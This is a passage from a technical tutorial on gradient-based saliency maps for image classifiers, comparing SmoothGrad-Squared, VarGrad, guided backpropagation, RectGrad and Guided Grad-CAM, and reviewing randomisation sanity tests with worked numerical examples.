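For the investor whose capital is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, the squared gradients are 1.1 and 100, so the second investment accounts for 98.9% of the sensitivity. Its share by absolute values would be 90.5%, but that percentage can't be interpreted as a share of the sensitivity. Shares of a squared gradient also add up over groups, so one can say, for example, that 60% of the sensitivity lies on the object and 40% on the background. Adding a pixel's three squared channel gradients, as the tutorial suggests for relevance scores in general, preserves the total.

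The tutorial points out that these are still shares of the score's sensitivity, not of the score itself. Squared gradients also lack completeness, which Sarpong and Commey define as the attributions adding up to the difference between the prediction and the reference prediction. Squaring doesn't cause this, since raw gradients and SmoothGrad lack completeness too.

Squaring destroys completeness in maps that have it, such as those from integrated gradients. The investor's two contributions, 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, add up to the final capital of 115,000 dollars, and the first is 91% of the total. Their squares add up to about 11.1 billion square dollars, a meaningless quantity, and the first square is 99% of that sum.

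### Squaring before averaging

SmoothGrad-Squared computes the gradient at each noisy copy, squares it and averages the squares. VarGrad, which Seo and colleagues credit to Adebayo and colleagues, uses the same gradients but takes their variance. Let $g_k$ be one feature's gradient at copy $k$ and $\bar g$ the mean over $n$ copies, which is the SmoothGrad value. Expanding the variance gives

$$\frac1n\sum_k (g_k-\bar g)^2 = \frac1n\sum_k g_k^2 - 2\bar g\,\frac1n\sum_k g_k + \bar g^2 = \frac1n\sum_k g_k^2 - \bar g^2,$$

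and therefore

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k g_k^2}_{\text{SmoothGrad-Squared}} = \underbrace{\bar g^2}_{\text{square of SmoothGrad}} + \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_k (g_k-\bar g)^2}_{\text{VarGrad}}.$$

The mean of the squares is the square of the mean plus the variance. Three pixels with four noisy copies each show how much the second term can matter:

| Pixel | Gradients at the four copies | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
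|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

SmoothGrad ranks them A, C, B. SmoothGrad-Squared puts B first, with A and C tied, and VarGrad ranks them B, C, A. Squaring the finished SmoothGrad map would give A, B and C values of 4, 0 and 1, which leaves the order unchanged, so B's rise under SmoothGrad-Squared comes entirely from squaring before averaging.

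SmoothGrad averages the slope with its sign, so B, whose slope keeps reversing, gets zero. SmoothGrad-Squared measures the typical size of the slope regardless of direction. VarGrad measures how much the slope varies from copy to copy, so A, the most dependable of the three pixels, gets zero. In a linear classifier every pixel is like A, so the VarGrad map is zero everywhere, even though SmoothGrad recovers the classifier's weights and SmoothGrad-Squared recovers them without their signs.

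The three methods also give different results for the edge detector from the previous section, $|x_1-x_2|$, whose gradient is always 1 or −1 for each pixel. With noise of 0.2, SmoothGrad gave the brighter pixel 0.97 at a strong edge and 0.14 at a faint one. SmoothGrad-Squared gives 1 at both edges, which matches the unit's equal sensitivity to them. VarGrad subtracts the square of SmoothGrad's value from this, which leaves about 0.07 at the strong edge and 0.98 at the faint one. So a VarGrad map would highlight the faint edge and barely show the strong one, the reverse of SmoothGrad.

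VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared give similar maps when the average gradient is near zero. Hooker and colleagues report that this seems to hold for many images. In these images, the mean gradient is much smaller than the mean squared gradient, and the two maps look alike. Both methods tend to rank whole objects highest, while the other methods they tested scatter their top pixels over the image. If the average gradient is that small, a SmoothGrad-Squared map mostly shows variation in the gradient, so interpreting either map depends on what that variation means.

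### From an unpublished variant to a default

Smilkov and colleagues' article on SmoothGrad describes only the signed average, but Hooker and colleagues note that the open-source code squares the gradients by default. They call the squared version, SmoothGrad-Squared, an unpublished variant and evaluate it separately. Xplique, a software library for explaining neural networks, calls the method SquareGrad and defaults to 50 copies and noise of 0.2. Its documentation page, *Square Grad*, also describes the method as an unpublished variant.

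As a result, "SmoothGrad" in a paper may refer to either quantity. Someone who ran the released code with its default settings and reported SmoothGrad maps actually reported SmoothGrad-Squared. For a pixel like B, SmoothGrad gives 0 and SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9. A negative value anywhere in the raw output rules out the squared version. If all the values are positive, the code may have squared the gradients or taken absolute values after averaging, and you can tell which only from the settings.

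### VarGrad and second derivatives

For a smooth score, the variation in a pixel's gradient comes from second derivatives. Near the original image,

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x+\epsilon) \approx \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x) + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\epsilon_j, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian. The first term is the same at every noisy copy, so it adds nothing to the variance. The noise values $\epsilon_j$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, so to leading order

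$$\mathrm{VarGrad}_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2,$$

which is the noise variance times the squared length of row $i$ of the Hessian. One entry in that row is the curvature of the score in pixel $i$ itself. The others record interactions, or how much a change in another pixel alters the slope of this one.

The score $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction between two features. At the origin, its gradient is (0, 0) and SmoothGrad gives both features zero, although changing both together changes the score. VarGrad gives each feature $\sigma^2$ there. At (3, 3), the gradient is (3, 3) and SmoothGrad-Squared gives each feature $9+\sigma^2$, but VarGrad still gives each $\sigma^2$.

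Seo and colleagues state this result more strongly, saying that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and unrelated to the ordinary saliency map. Their theorem assumes that there are many noisy copies and that the score has enough continuous derivatives on a ball containing all of them. The gradient at the original image then cancels, as in the derivation above. For example, adding a linear function to the score changes the gradient but not VarGrad.

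But VarGrad still depends on the gradients at the noisy copies, which are its only input. Doubling a network's score doubles the gradient and quadruples VarGrad. The later terms of their series are also incomplete, because the derivation omits the covariance between different odd powers of the noise. For example, if a gradient is $\epsilon+\epsilon^3$, its variance is $\sigma^2+6\sigma^4+15\sigma^6$, but their formula leaves out $6\sigma^4$. Neither problem affects the leading term.

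In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so this formula predicts a blank map. VarGrad comes from ReLUs that are on in some noisy copies and off in others. For the single ReLU at $x=-0.1$ with noise of 0.2, the gradient is 1 in 31% of copies and 0 in the rest, which gives a VarGrad of $0.31\times0.69\approx0.21$. VarGrad is highest, at 0.25, when the input is exactly at the corner, and falls toward zero on either side. A unit that is on in every copy therefore adds nothing to VarGrad, however strongly it affects the score. This could be one reason why VarGrad maps look sparse, as Seo and colleagues observed on Inception V3 with noise of 0.025 and 50 copies.

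### A bound on each pixel's effect

The average squared derivative has also been used in engineering for global sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in a model's inputs makes its output uncertain. A standard measure is an input's total effect, the output variance that remains on average when all the other inputs are fixed. This includes the input's interactions with the others, and dividing it by the total variance gives the total Sobol index. Estimating these indices takes many model runs, which is hardly practical for an image with 150,528 input values.

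*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) surveys alternatives that require less computation. The most useful of them, $\mathbb{E}[(\partial S/\partial x_i)^2]$, has the same formula as SmoothGrad-Squared. Finding all the derivatives at a point with reverse-mode differentiation, which includes backpropagation, takes about four to six times as much computation as running the model. However, an engineer's distribution describes real uncertainty about the inputs, whereas the user of a saliency method chooses the noise.

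Sobol and Kucherenko proved in 2009 that the measure limits the total effect. In the notation of saliency maps, with Gaussian noise and $V_i$ for the total effect of input value $i$ on the score,

$$V_i \le \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

The proof uses the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function of one normal variable by $\sigma^2$ times its mean squared derivative. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) gives a short version of the argument in a more general setting. It fixes all inputs but one, applies the inequality to the resulting function of one variable, and averages over the fixed inputs. For uniform noise on an interval of length $L$, the constant is $L^2/\pi^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss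 and colleagues, 2012) extended the bound to a broad class of other distributions.

Kucherenko and Iooss also give a lower bound that uses the mean derivative. With the noise centred on the original image, it is $\sigma^2$ times the square of the SmoothGrad value. Putting the two bounds together with the mean-variance identity gives

$$\sigma^2\,\mathrm{SG}_i^2 \;\le\; V_i \;\le\; \sigma^2\left(\mathrm{SG}_i^2 + \mathrm{VarGrad}_i\right).$$

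So a pixel's effect on the score lies between two numbers computed from the same set of gradients, and VarGrad determines how far apart they are. Suppose the four gradients listed for A, B and C represent their whole distributions. In units of $\sigma^2$, A's effect is exactly 4, B's is between 0 and 9, and C's is between 1 and 4. SmoothGrad-Squared ranks B first even though its effect might be negligible, and SmoothGrad ranks B last even though its effect might be more than twice A's.

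The upper bound can be exact. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) gives an example with two standard normal inputs, each with a mean squared derivative of 1, where each index and its bound are both 1/2. The bound is also exact for $x_1x_2$ at the origin, where each feature's total effect is $\sigma^4$, all of it interaction. The lower bound there is zero. *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices* (2019) explains that lower bounds of this kind cover only the effect an input has by itself, and can be improved by including functions of several inputs.

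At other times the upper bound is far too high. Suppose one feature adds $-0.06\cos(50x)$ to the score, a ripple that never moves it by more than 0.06 from its central value. Its gradient is $3\sin(50x)$, which swings between −3 and 3. With noise of 0.1, the results for this feature and for one with a steady slope of 1 are:

| Feature | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | Upper bound on effect | Actual effect |
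|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | about 0 | 4.5 | 0.045 | 0.0018 |
| Steady slope | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The ripple's effect is less than a fifth of the steady feature's, but its SmoothGrad-Squared value is 4.5 times as large. A high value can therefore reflect either a real interaction, as with $x_1x_2$, or merely an unstable gradient, and the map alone doesn't show which. Varying the pixel over the noise range and recording the score can show which, but this is feasible only for a few pixels.

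Kucherenko and Iooss likewise advise using the mean squared derivative to screen out unimportant inputs, because a small value guarantees a small total effect. It ranks the important inputs reliably only when the model is close to linear. For highly non-linear models, its ranking can be very different from the ranking by total effect. Deep image classifiers are highly non-linear, so the dark parts of a SmoothGrad-Squared map deserve more trust than the order of the bright parts.

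Even the dark parts need some care. With noise of 0.15, an input value that scores 0.01 can contribute a standard deviation of at most 0.015 to the score. But the bound for a group is the sum of the individual bounds, and for 100,000 such values it allows a standard deviation of 4.7. A large dark background may matter a good deal as a whole. (The calculation also needs the original numbers, since rescaling the map for display removes the units.)

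### The frequency view

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse squaring and noise by breaking the score into waves. The waves run along a pixel's brightness rather than across the picture: a high frequency means that the score rises and falls many times as one pixel goes from black to white. Differentiating a wave of frequency $\omega$ multiplies it by $2\pi\omega$, so the gradient exaggerates fast waves. They offer this as a reason why raw gradient maps look scattered. Adding noise and averaging damps the fast waves again. Between them, the two operations should favour a band of intermediate frequencies, and for SmoothGrad-Squared the paper gives each frequency the weight

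$$\omega^2 e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}.$$

This weight peaks near $\omega = 0.11/\sigma$, so more noise would shift the map towards slower waves.

The idea of an intermediate band is sound for the plain average, but the formula fails for the average of squares. Take a single wave, $\sin(2\pi\omega x)$. Noise multiplies its average slope by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, which goes to zero as the noise grows. Its average squared slope is

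$$2\pi^2\omega^2\left[1+\cos(4\pi\omega x)\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\right],$$

which settles at $2\pi^2\omega^2$. The exponential from the paper's formula does appear, but it removes only the dependence on $x$ and leaves the wave's average contribution intact. The slip is in an appendix, where the derivation treats the product of the gradient and the noise weighting as if it were a convolution. For the ripple above, with noise of 0.1, the formula gives a factor of $e^{-50}$, or practically nothing, whereas the actual value is 4.5.

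SmoothGrad-Squared blurs the squared gradient as a function of the image, so its maps should change less between similar images. Unlike SmoothGrad, it does not remove fast fluctuations, because squaring makes them positive and they remain in the average.

The paper's main practical warning still holds, that changing the noise level can reverse the order of two pixels in a SmoothGrad-Squared map. Mehrpanah and colleagues show maps of the same photograph that differ visibly for this reason. A ReLU is enough to cause a reversal. Suppose one feature has a constant slope of 1, so it always scores 1, and another passes through a ReLU at $x=-0.1$ whose output the network multiplies by 3. With noise of 0.05, the second feature scores about 0.2 and ranks below the first. With noise of 0.2, it scores 2.8 and ranks above it.

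They also have an argument for squaring that does not depend on the formula. A signed average can change sign as the range of averaging widens, and if it changes continuously it must pass through zero on the way. They prove this for averages along a path, as in integrated gradients, but Gaussian noise can have the same effect. A gradient of $1-3\cos(50x)$ at $x=0$ gives:

| Noise $\sigma$ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared |
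|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | −2 | 4 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.5 |

At a noise level of 0.03, SmoothGrad gives the feature a near-zero value, which makes it look irrelevant, while SmoothGrad-Squared keeps it visible at every noise level. The near-zero value is still a correct average slope. It would be a failure if one wanted to know whether the score is sensitive to the feature, but not if one wanted the average direction of the effect.

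Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two ways to remove the user's choice of noise level. One selects the noise level $\sigma$ at which $\sigma^{5/2}$ times the average squared gradient is largest. The factor $\sigma^{5/2}$ comes from the faulty formula, and the rule works only if the product has a single peak. For a linear score, the average squared gradient is the same at every noise level, so the product keeps growing with $\sigma$ and the rule cannot select a level.

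The other proposal, SpectralLens, averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels from 0 to 1. It doesn't need the formula, because it amounts to SmoothGrad-Squared with a mixture of weak and strong noise. This replaces the choice of a single noise level with the choice of a range. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's value is highest. ArgLens may be more informative than SpectralLens because it shows the dependence on noise instead of averaging over it.

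*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, returns to the plain gradient and to ordinary spatial frequency. Spatial frequency describes how finely a map varies across the picture, and the paper summarises a map by its expected frequency, which is high for speckle and low for smooth patches. Methods such as SmoothGrad lower the expected frequency. The paper calls the size of this drop the explanation gap and treats it as a measure of lost faithfulness.

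This quantifies a trade-off that people usually judge by eye, but it is an incomplete measure of faithfulness. A map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency, so the gap between them is zero even if the mirrored map highlights the wrong side of the picture.

### Outliers and the number of copies

An average of squares gives a single large gradient more weight than several moderate ones. Pixel C ties with pixel A because of its gradient at one copy in four. If that gradient were 40 instead of 4, pixel C's SmoothGrad value would rise from 1 to 10, and its SmoothGrad-Squared value from 4 to 400.

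When spikes are rare, a pixel's rank can depend on which noisy copies are sampled. Suppose a pixel has a gradient of 20 at 1% of all possible noisy copies and 0 at the others. Its true SmoothGrad-Squared value is 4, while a pixel with a steady gradient of 1 has a value of 1. A run with 50 copies has a 61% chance of including no spikes, which gives the first pixel a value of 0. In the other 39% of runs, its value is at least 8, so the order of the two pixels changes from run to run. SmoothGrad, by contrast, would rank the steady pixel first in about 99 runs out of 100.

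Computing the map twice with fresh noise and comparing the rankings reveals this kind of instability. More copies reduce it but don't change how heavily squaring weights spikes. An alternative is to average absolute values. Kucherenko and Iooss describe the same change to the Morris method, an older screening technique that averages slopes over large steps. Slopes of opposite sign cancelled in models that both rise and fall, so Campolongo and colleagues switched to absolute values. For pixels A, B and C, the average absolute gradients are 2, 3 and 1. B still ranks first, but C's one large gradient no longer ties it with A.

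## Why are guided backpropagation maps so sharp, and do they show what the model learned?

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass, not the input. It needs only one pass, and its maps show crisp outlines where a raw gradient map shows speckle. But the altered pass no longer computes the derivative of the score, so the maps can't be interpreted in the same way as gradient maps.

### Three ways back through a ReLU

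Guided backpropagation builds on the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. Zeiler and Fergus used the deconvnet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) to show what input pattern had caused a given activation inside an image network. They chose one unit in a layer, set the layer's other activations to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. At each layer they undid the pooling, applied a ReLU to the signal and then applied the filters backwards. Undoing max-pooling requires records, called switches, of which position in each window held the largest value.

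In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network without max-pooling. It therefore lacked the switches that a deconvnet normally uses, and the deconvnet gave no recognisable picture for the network's higher layers. The deconvnet differs from ordinary backpropagation mainly in how it treats ReLUs. Springenberg and colleagues combined the two treatments and called the result guided backpropagation.

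Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above. For three units with $z = (1, 2, -1)$ and $R = (2, -1, 3)$, the rules give:

| Method | The signal $R$ continues if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | $z > 0$ | (2, −1, 0) |
| Deconvnet | $R > 0$ | (2, 0, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | $z > 0$ and $R > 0$ | (2, 0, 0) |

A negative signal at a unit means the unit lowers the activation under study. Guided backpropagation blocks these signals at every ReLU, so the map shows only what raises the activation through an unbroken chain of positive signals. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither their rule nor the deconvnet's computes a true gradient.

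They compared guided backpropagation with the deconvnet by eye. The deconvnet needs switches from max-pooling layers, so they added max-pooling to their network after training. As a control, they also used a network that had max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation produced cleaner pictures in both. They wanted to see what units in the higher layers had learned to respond to, which is a different task from weighing the evidence for one class against another.

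Besides removing minus signs from the map, blocking negative signals can make an input with no effect look important or hide one that matters. Take the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ at the point (1, 1). Near this point the score equals $x_2$, so the raw gradient is (0, 1). Guided backpropagation blocks the signal of −1 at the second ReLU and returns (1, 1), so $x_1$ looks as important as $x_2$ although changing it slightly has no effect. With the score $5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x=1$, the score falls as $x$ rises, but guided backpropagation gives $x$ a value of zero. Squaring the raw gradient would lose the sign of this effect but keep its size.

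### Recovering the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel explain the sharpness in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) by starting with a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so a map of what it has learned should look like noise. The raw gradient does, but guided backpropagation returns a recognisable copy of the input photograph.

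A small example shows why. Suppose a patch of the image has two pixels with values (1, 0), and six filters look at it. A filter's ReLU is open if the filter and the patch have a positive dot product, which here just means that the filter's first number is positive. The score gives each filter a weight of +1 or −1:

| Filter | ReLU | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | open | +1 |
| (0.6, −0.7) | open | +1 |
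| (0.9, 0.3) | open | −1 |
| (0.5, −0.2) | open | −1 |
| (−0.9, 0.2) | shut | +1 |
| (−0.3, −0.8) | shut | +1 |

Guided backpropagation adds up the open filters with positive weights. The total is (1.4, −0.2), which points almost exactly in the direction of the patch. Every open filter resembles the patch to some degree, so when filters are only added, the resemblance accumulates while the differences tend to cancel. The raw gradient also subtracts the open filters with negative weights, which removes the resemblance and leaves (0, −0.3). The deconvnet adds the four filters with positive weights whether or not their ReLUs are open. Two of them resemble the negative of the patch, and the total is (0.2, −0.8).

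With many random filters this becomes a theorem. If the filter weights $w$ come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $c$, then for a patch $y$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w^{\top}y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}.$$

Guided backpropagation reproduces the pattern in each image patch, and the overlapping patches combine to form the image again. The copy is not exact, because faint patches come out as strong as bold ones. The choice of class affects only which filters have positive weights, and with enough filters, any random half gives the same average.

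The number of filters needed for a close copy of the image grows with the number of input values each filter covers. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters are needed when each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values. A unit in a fully connected layer covers the whole image, which for a normal photograph means 150,528 values. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters returned a clear picture of a tabby cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 units returned noise. Even after they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 units, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Much of the sharpness therefore comes from the way convolutional networks divide an image into small patches.

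The same theory explains why the deconvnet does poorly without switches. Max-pooling usually selects a unit whose ReLU is active, so the switches restore most of the information about the forward pass that the deconvnet otherwise ignores. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random network, the deconvnet produced a picture of the cat instead of noise.

Training changes the map mostly by removing parts of the image from it. Trained filters in the early layers respond to edges, so they filter out flat patches, and later layers filter out more. The map of a trained network shows only the patches that remain. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. They tested which layers matter in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. When they kept the trained convolutional layers but gave the fully connected layers random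 weights, the map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's. Randomising only the first convolutional layer made the map blurry.

A guided backpropagation map shows which patterns the model's convolutional layers have learned to let through, but very little about how the top layers turn those patterns into a class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images and found that the raw gradient map changed far more between classes than the guided map did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the raw gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the guided map.

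Their explanation for the trained case is looser than the theorem. They plot histograms of the weights leading into two units of the first fully connected layer, find them nearly identical, and infer that all units in this layer have nearly the same guided map. If so, the final map would look the same for every class, because it would be a sum of nearly identical pictures with positive weights. But two units can have the same histogram and attach their weights to completely different inputs. The inference relies on the assumption that there are so many weights that only their distribution matters. This is plausible but they do not prove it, although the experiments support the conclusion without it.

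### Why later layers lose their influence

Other modified rules have the same weakness for a different reason. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied methods that pass the score down the network as shares of credit instead of derivatives. Under the most common rule, each unit divides its credit among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. If three units contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 3/4, 1/4 and none of the credit.

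No share is ever negative, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. Repeated multiplication of this kind makes different signals alike. Take a layer that sends 70% of the first unit's credit to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and divides the second unit's credit 40% to 60%. One class starts with all its credit on the first unit, another with all of it on the second:

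| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers the two classes have practically the same explanation. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every signal into the same pattern, and the layers above it can change only that pattern's strength or sign. The ordinary gradient doesn't tend toward rank one in this way, because its matrices contain negative numbers. For instance, a layer that sends $(a, b)$ to $(a-b, a+b)$ rotates every signal by 45 degrees, so two signals at right angles stay at right angles through any number of such layers.

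The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, because its matrices contain negative weights. Sixt and colleagues describe its problem as a different failure and defer to Nie and colleagues for the theory, but they include it in their measurements. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, they replaced the signal at a late layer with two random vectors and propagated both back to the image, using 200 photographs and five random vectors for each. For nearly all the modified rules, including guided backpropagation, the two resulting signals had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

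DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that passed. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is good evidence that discarding negative signals, which makes these maps clean, also makes them insensitive to the class.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few users noticed because photographs in the standard datasets usually contain one object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain.

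### Guided Grad-CAM and RectGrad

One way to restore the class is to multiply the guided map by a second map that depends on it. Grad-CAM provides such a map from the last convolutional layer, whose units form a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map and $Z$ the number of positions in it. Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

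The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class score over one feature map. $L_c$ highlights the positions where the feature maps that raise the class score are active. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges $L_c$ to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

The product is both sharp and dependent on the class, but the sharpness and the dependence come from different factors. In ResNet-50 the last grid is 7 by 7, so on a 224 by 224 image each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose two pixels in one block have guided values of 5 and 1. If the coarse map gives the block 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", the pixels get 4 and 0.8 for the cat, and 1 and 0.2 for the dog. The first pixel is five times as bright as the second in both maps. The class can dim or brighten a region, but the fine detail inside it, which makes the map look so precise,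 is the same for every class. (Guided Integrated Gradients, despite its name, is an unrelated path method.)

RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, changes the backward rule again. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, let a signal through a ReLU only if the unit's activation $a$ times the signal $R$ exceeds a threshold:

$$R \text{ continues if } aR > \tau, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

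The product of a unit's activation and its signal estimates how much the unit contributes to the score. Take four units with activations (1, 2, 0.5, 3) and signals (2, 0.3, 4, 0.1). The products are 2, 0.6, 2 and 0.3, so with a threshold of 1, RectGrad passes back (2, 0, 4, 0). Guided backpropagation would pass all four signals. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the result by the pixel values and sets negative products to zero. With $\tau = 0$, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation followed by this input step.

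Kim and colleagues set $\tau$ separately for each layer, so that a fixed percentage of units falls below it. On a photograph of a butterfly, raising the percentage from 20% to 80% made little difference, which they attributed to most activations being zero. Between 80% and 90%, the map showed the butterfly along with flowers and grass. Above 95%, it showed only the spots on the wing. Their main results use 98%, so at most 2% of the units in each layer pass anything on.

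The reported results favour RectGrad. In one test, the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image was covered with a patch of random pixels, which could not help with classification. A version of RectGrad with a special rule for pooling layers placed the least attribution on the patch, closely followed by DeepLIFT. RectGrad also placed less attribution on backgrounds than the other methods. In a removal test, where a lower score is better, RectGrad scored 0.539, guided backpropagation 0.550 and deleting pixels at random 0.556. The gap between RectGrad and random deletion was wider in the reverse test, which deletes the pixels that a map ranks lowest. RectGrad scored 0.338 there and random deletion scored 0.444.

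The patch test is weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues count attribution to the patch as an error because the patch carries no information about the label. But the patch was the same in all images, so training did not push the network to become insensitive to it. If changing the patch's pixels would change the score, a sensitivity map that highlights them is correct.

Multiplying by the input also gives mid-tones almost no attribution, however much they matter, because ImageNet pixel values are usually centred on zero. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) points this out and suggests dropping the multiplication. The problem is the same as the black-ball problem in the first section, except that it affects grey pixels instead of black ones.

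Kim and colleagues say that RectGrad, unlike guided backpropagation, is sensitive to the class. They compared maps before and after an adversarial change to the image and saw large differences, though not for every image. Sixt and colleagues disagree. They ran RectGrad at the recommended setting of 98 and counted it among the methods whose maps don't depend on the later layers. Both observations may be correct. A small change to the image can push units across a strict threshold anywhere in the network, which would alter the map without showing why the class changed. Sixt and colleagues isolated the later layers, so their result is better evidence about class sensitivity.

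### The randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues turned such suspicions into two general tests. One is the weight test. The previous section described its cascading version, in which they randomised Inception V3 from the top layer down in 17 steps. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

The label test checks whether the map depends on what the labels meant. It compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network trained on shuffled labels does no better than chance on new images. The test used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothes.

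Besides judging the maps by eye and by rank correlation, with and without signs, they used structural similarity, which compares local brightness and contrast, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. The results were:

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| SmoothGrad | No separate verdict in the summary | Map changes substantially |
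| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change reported | Map changes but still highlights the digit |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change reported | Listed as failing |

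For a linear classifier SmoothGrad returns the weights themselves, so there it must change when they do.

The entries for the last two methods under random weights need correcting. Sixt and colleagues found and confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues that kept both kinds of map identical when early layers were randomised. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, their own guided backpropagation maps stayed the same. Nie and colleagues similarly found that the maps depended on the early layers but not on the top ones. Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on some of the model's weights, although later articles often claim that it ignores them altogether.

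The outlines that remain in the other maps have two sources. The first is that gradient times input and integrated gradients multiply by the pixel values, so the image is visible in the map even when the other factor is random. The second is that raw gradients themselves change at edges in the image. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by analysing a network with a single 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. The same ReLUs are active around every pixel in a flat region, so the gradient is constant there. It changes where the image changes, so edges appear in the map even if the filter is random.

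Cascading randomisation also leaves part of the network intact for most of the test. When only the top layers are random, every ReLU below them is active or inactive exactly as before, and regions where the lower units are inactive still get no gradient. Even a perfectly faithful map would therefore keep some of its structure. As a rough guide to how much similarity to expect, Sixt and colleagues switched from the correct class to a random one and compared the two maps. Their structural similarity was 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that responded to the switch and very close to 1 for methods that did not. The test separates these two groups well, but small differences among the methods that respond are weak evidence of which is more faithful.

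### Signs and black pixels

The first published objection was to how the maps were compared. An early version of the study, the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that, for integrated gradients on MNIST, the similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

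One choice was to include pixels that integrated gradients sets to zero by definition. With a black reference input, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero whatever the network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. All these ties push the rank correlation up. If a share $s$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the rest are positive and unrelated, the correlation is about

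$$\frac{3s}{3s + (1-s)^2}.$$

This is 0.86 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.98 at $s = 0.8$, so two maps with nothing in common would look almost identical by this measure.

The other choice was to take absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero as the weights became random. With absolute values, and counting only the non-black pixels, it dropped sharply once the output layer was random and then levelled off at about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly showed that this remaining correlation comes from multiplying by the input, since multiplying the same image by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.42. They also noted that the random networks' attributions added up to almost nothing, as completeness requires when the score itself has collapsed, but rescaling each map for display hides this.

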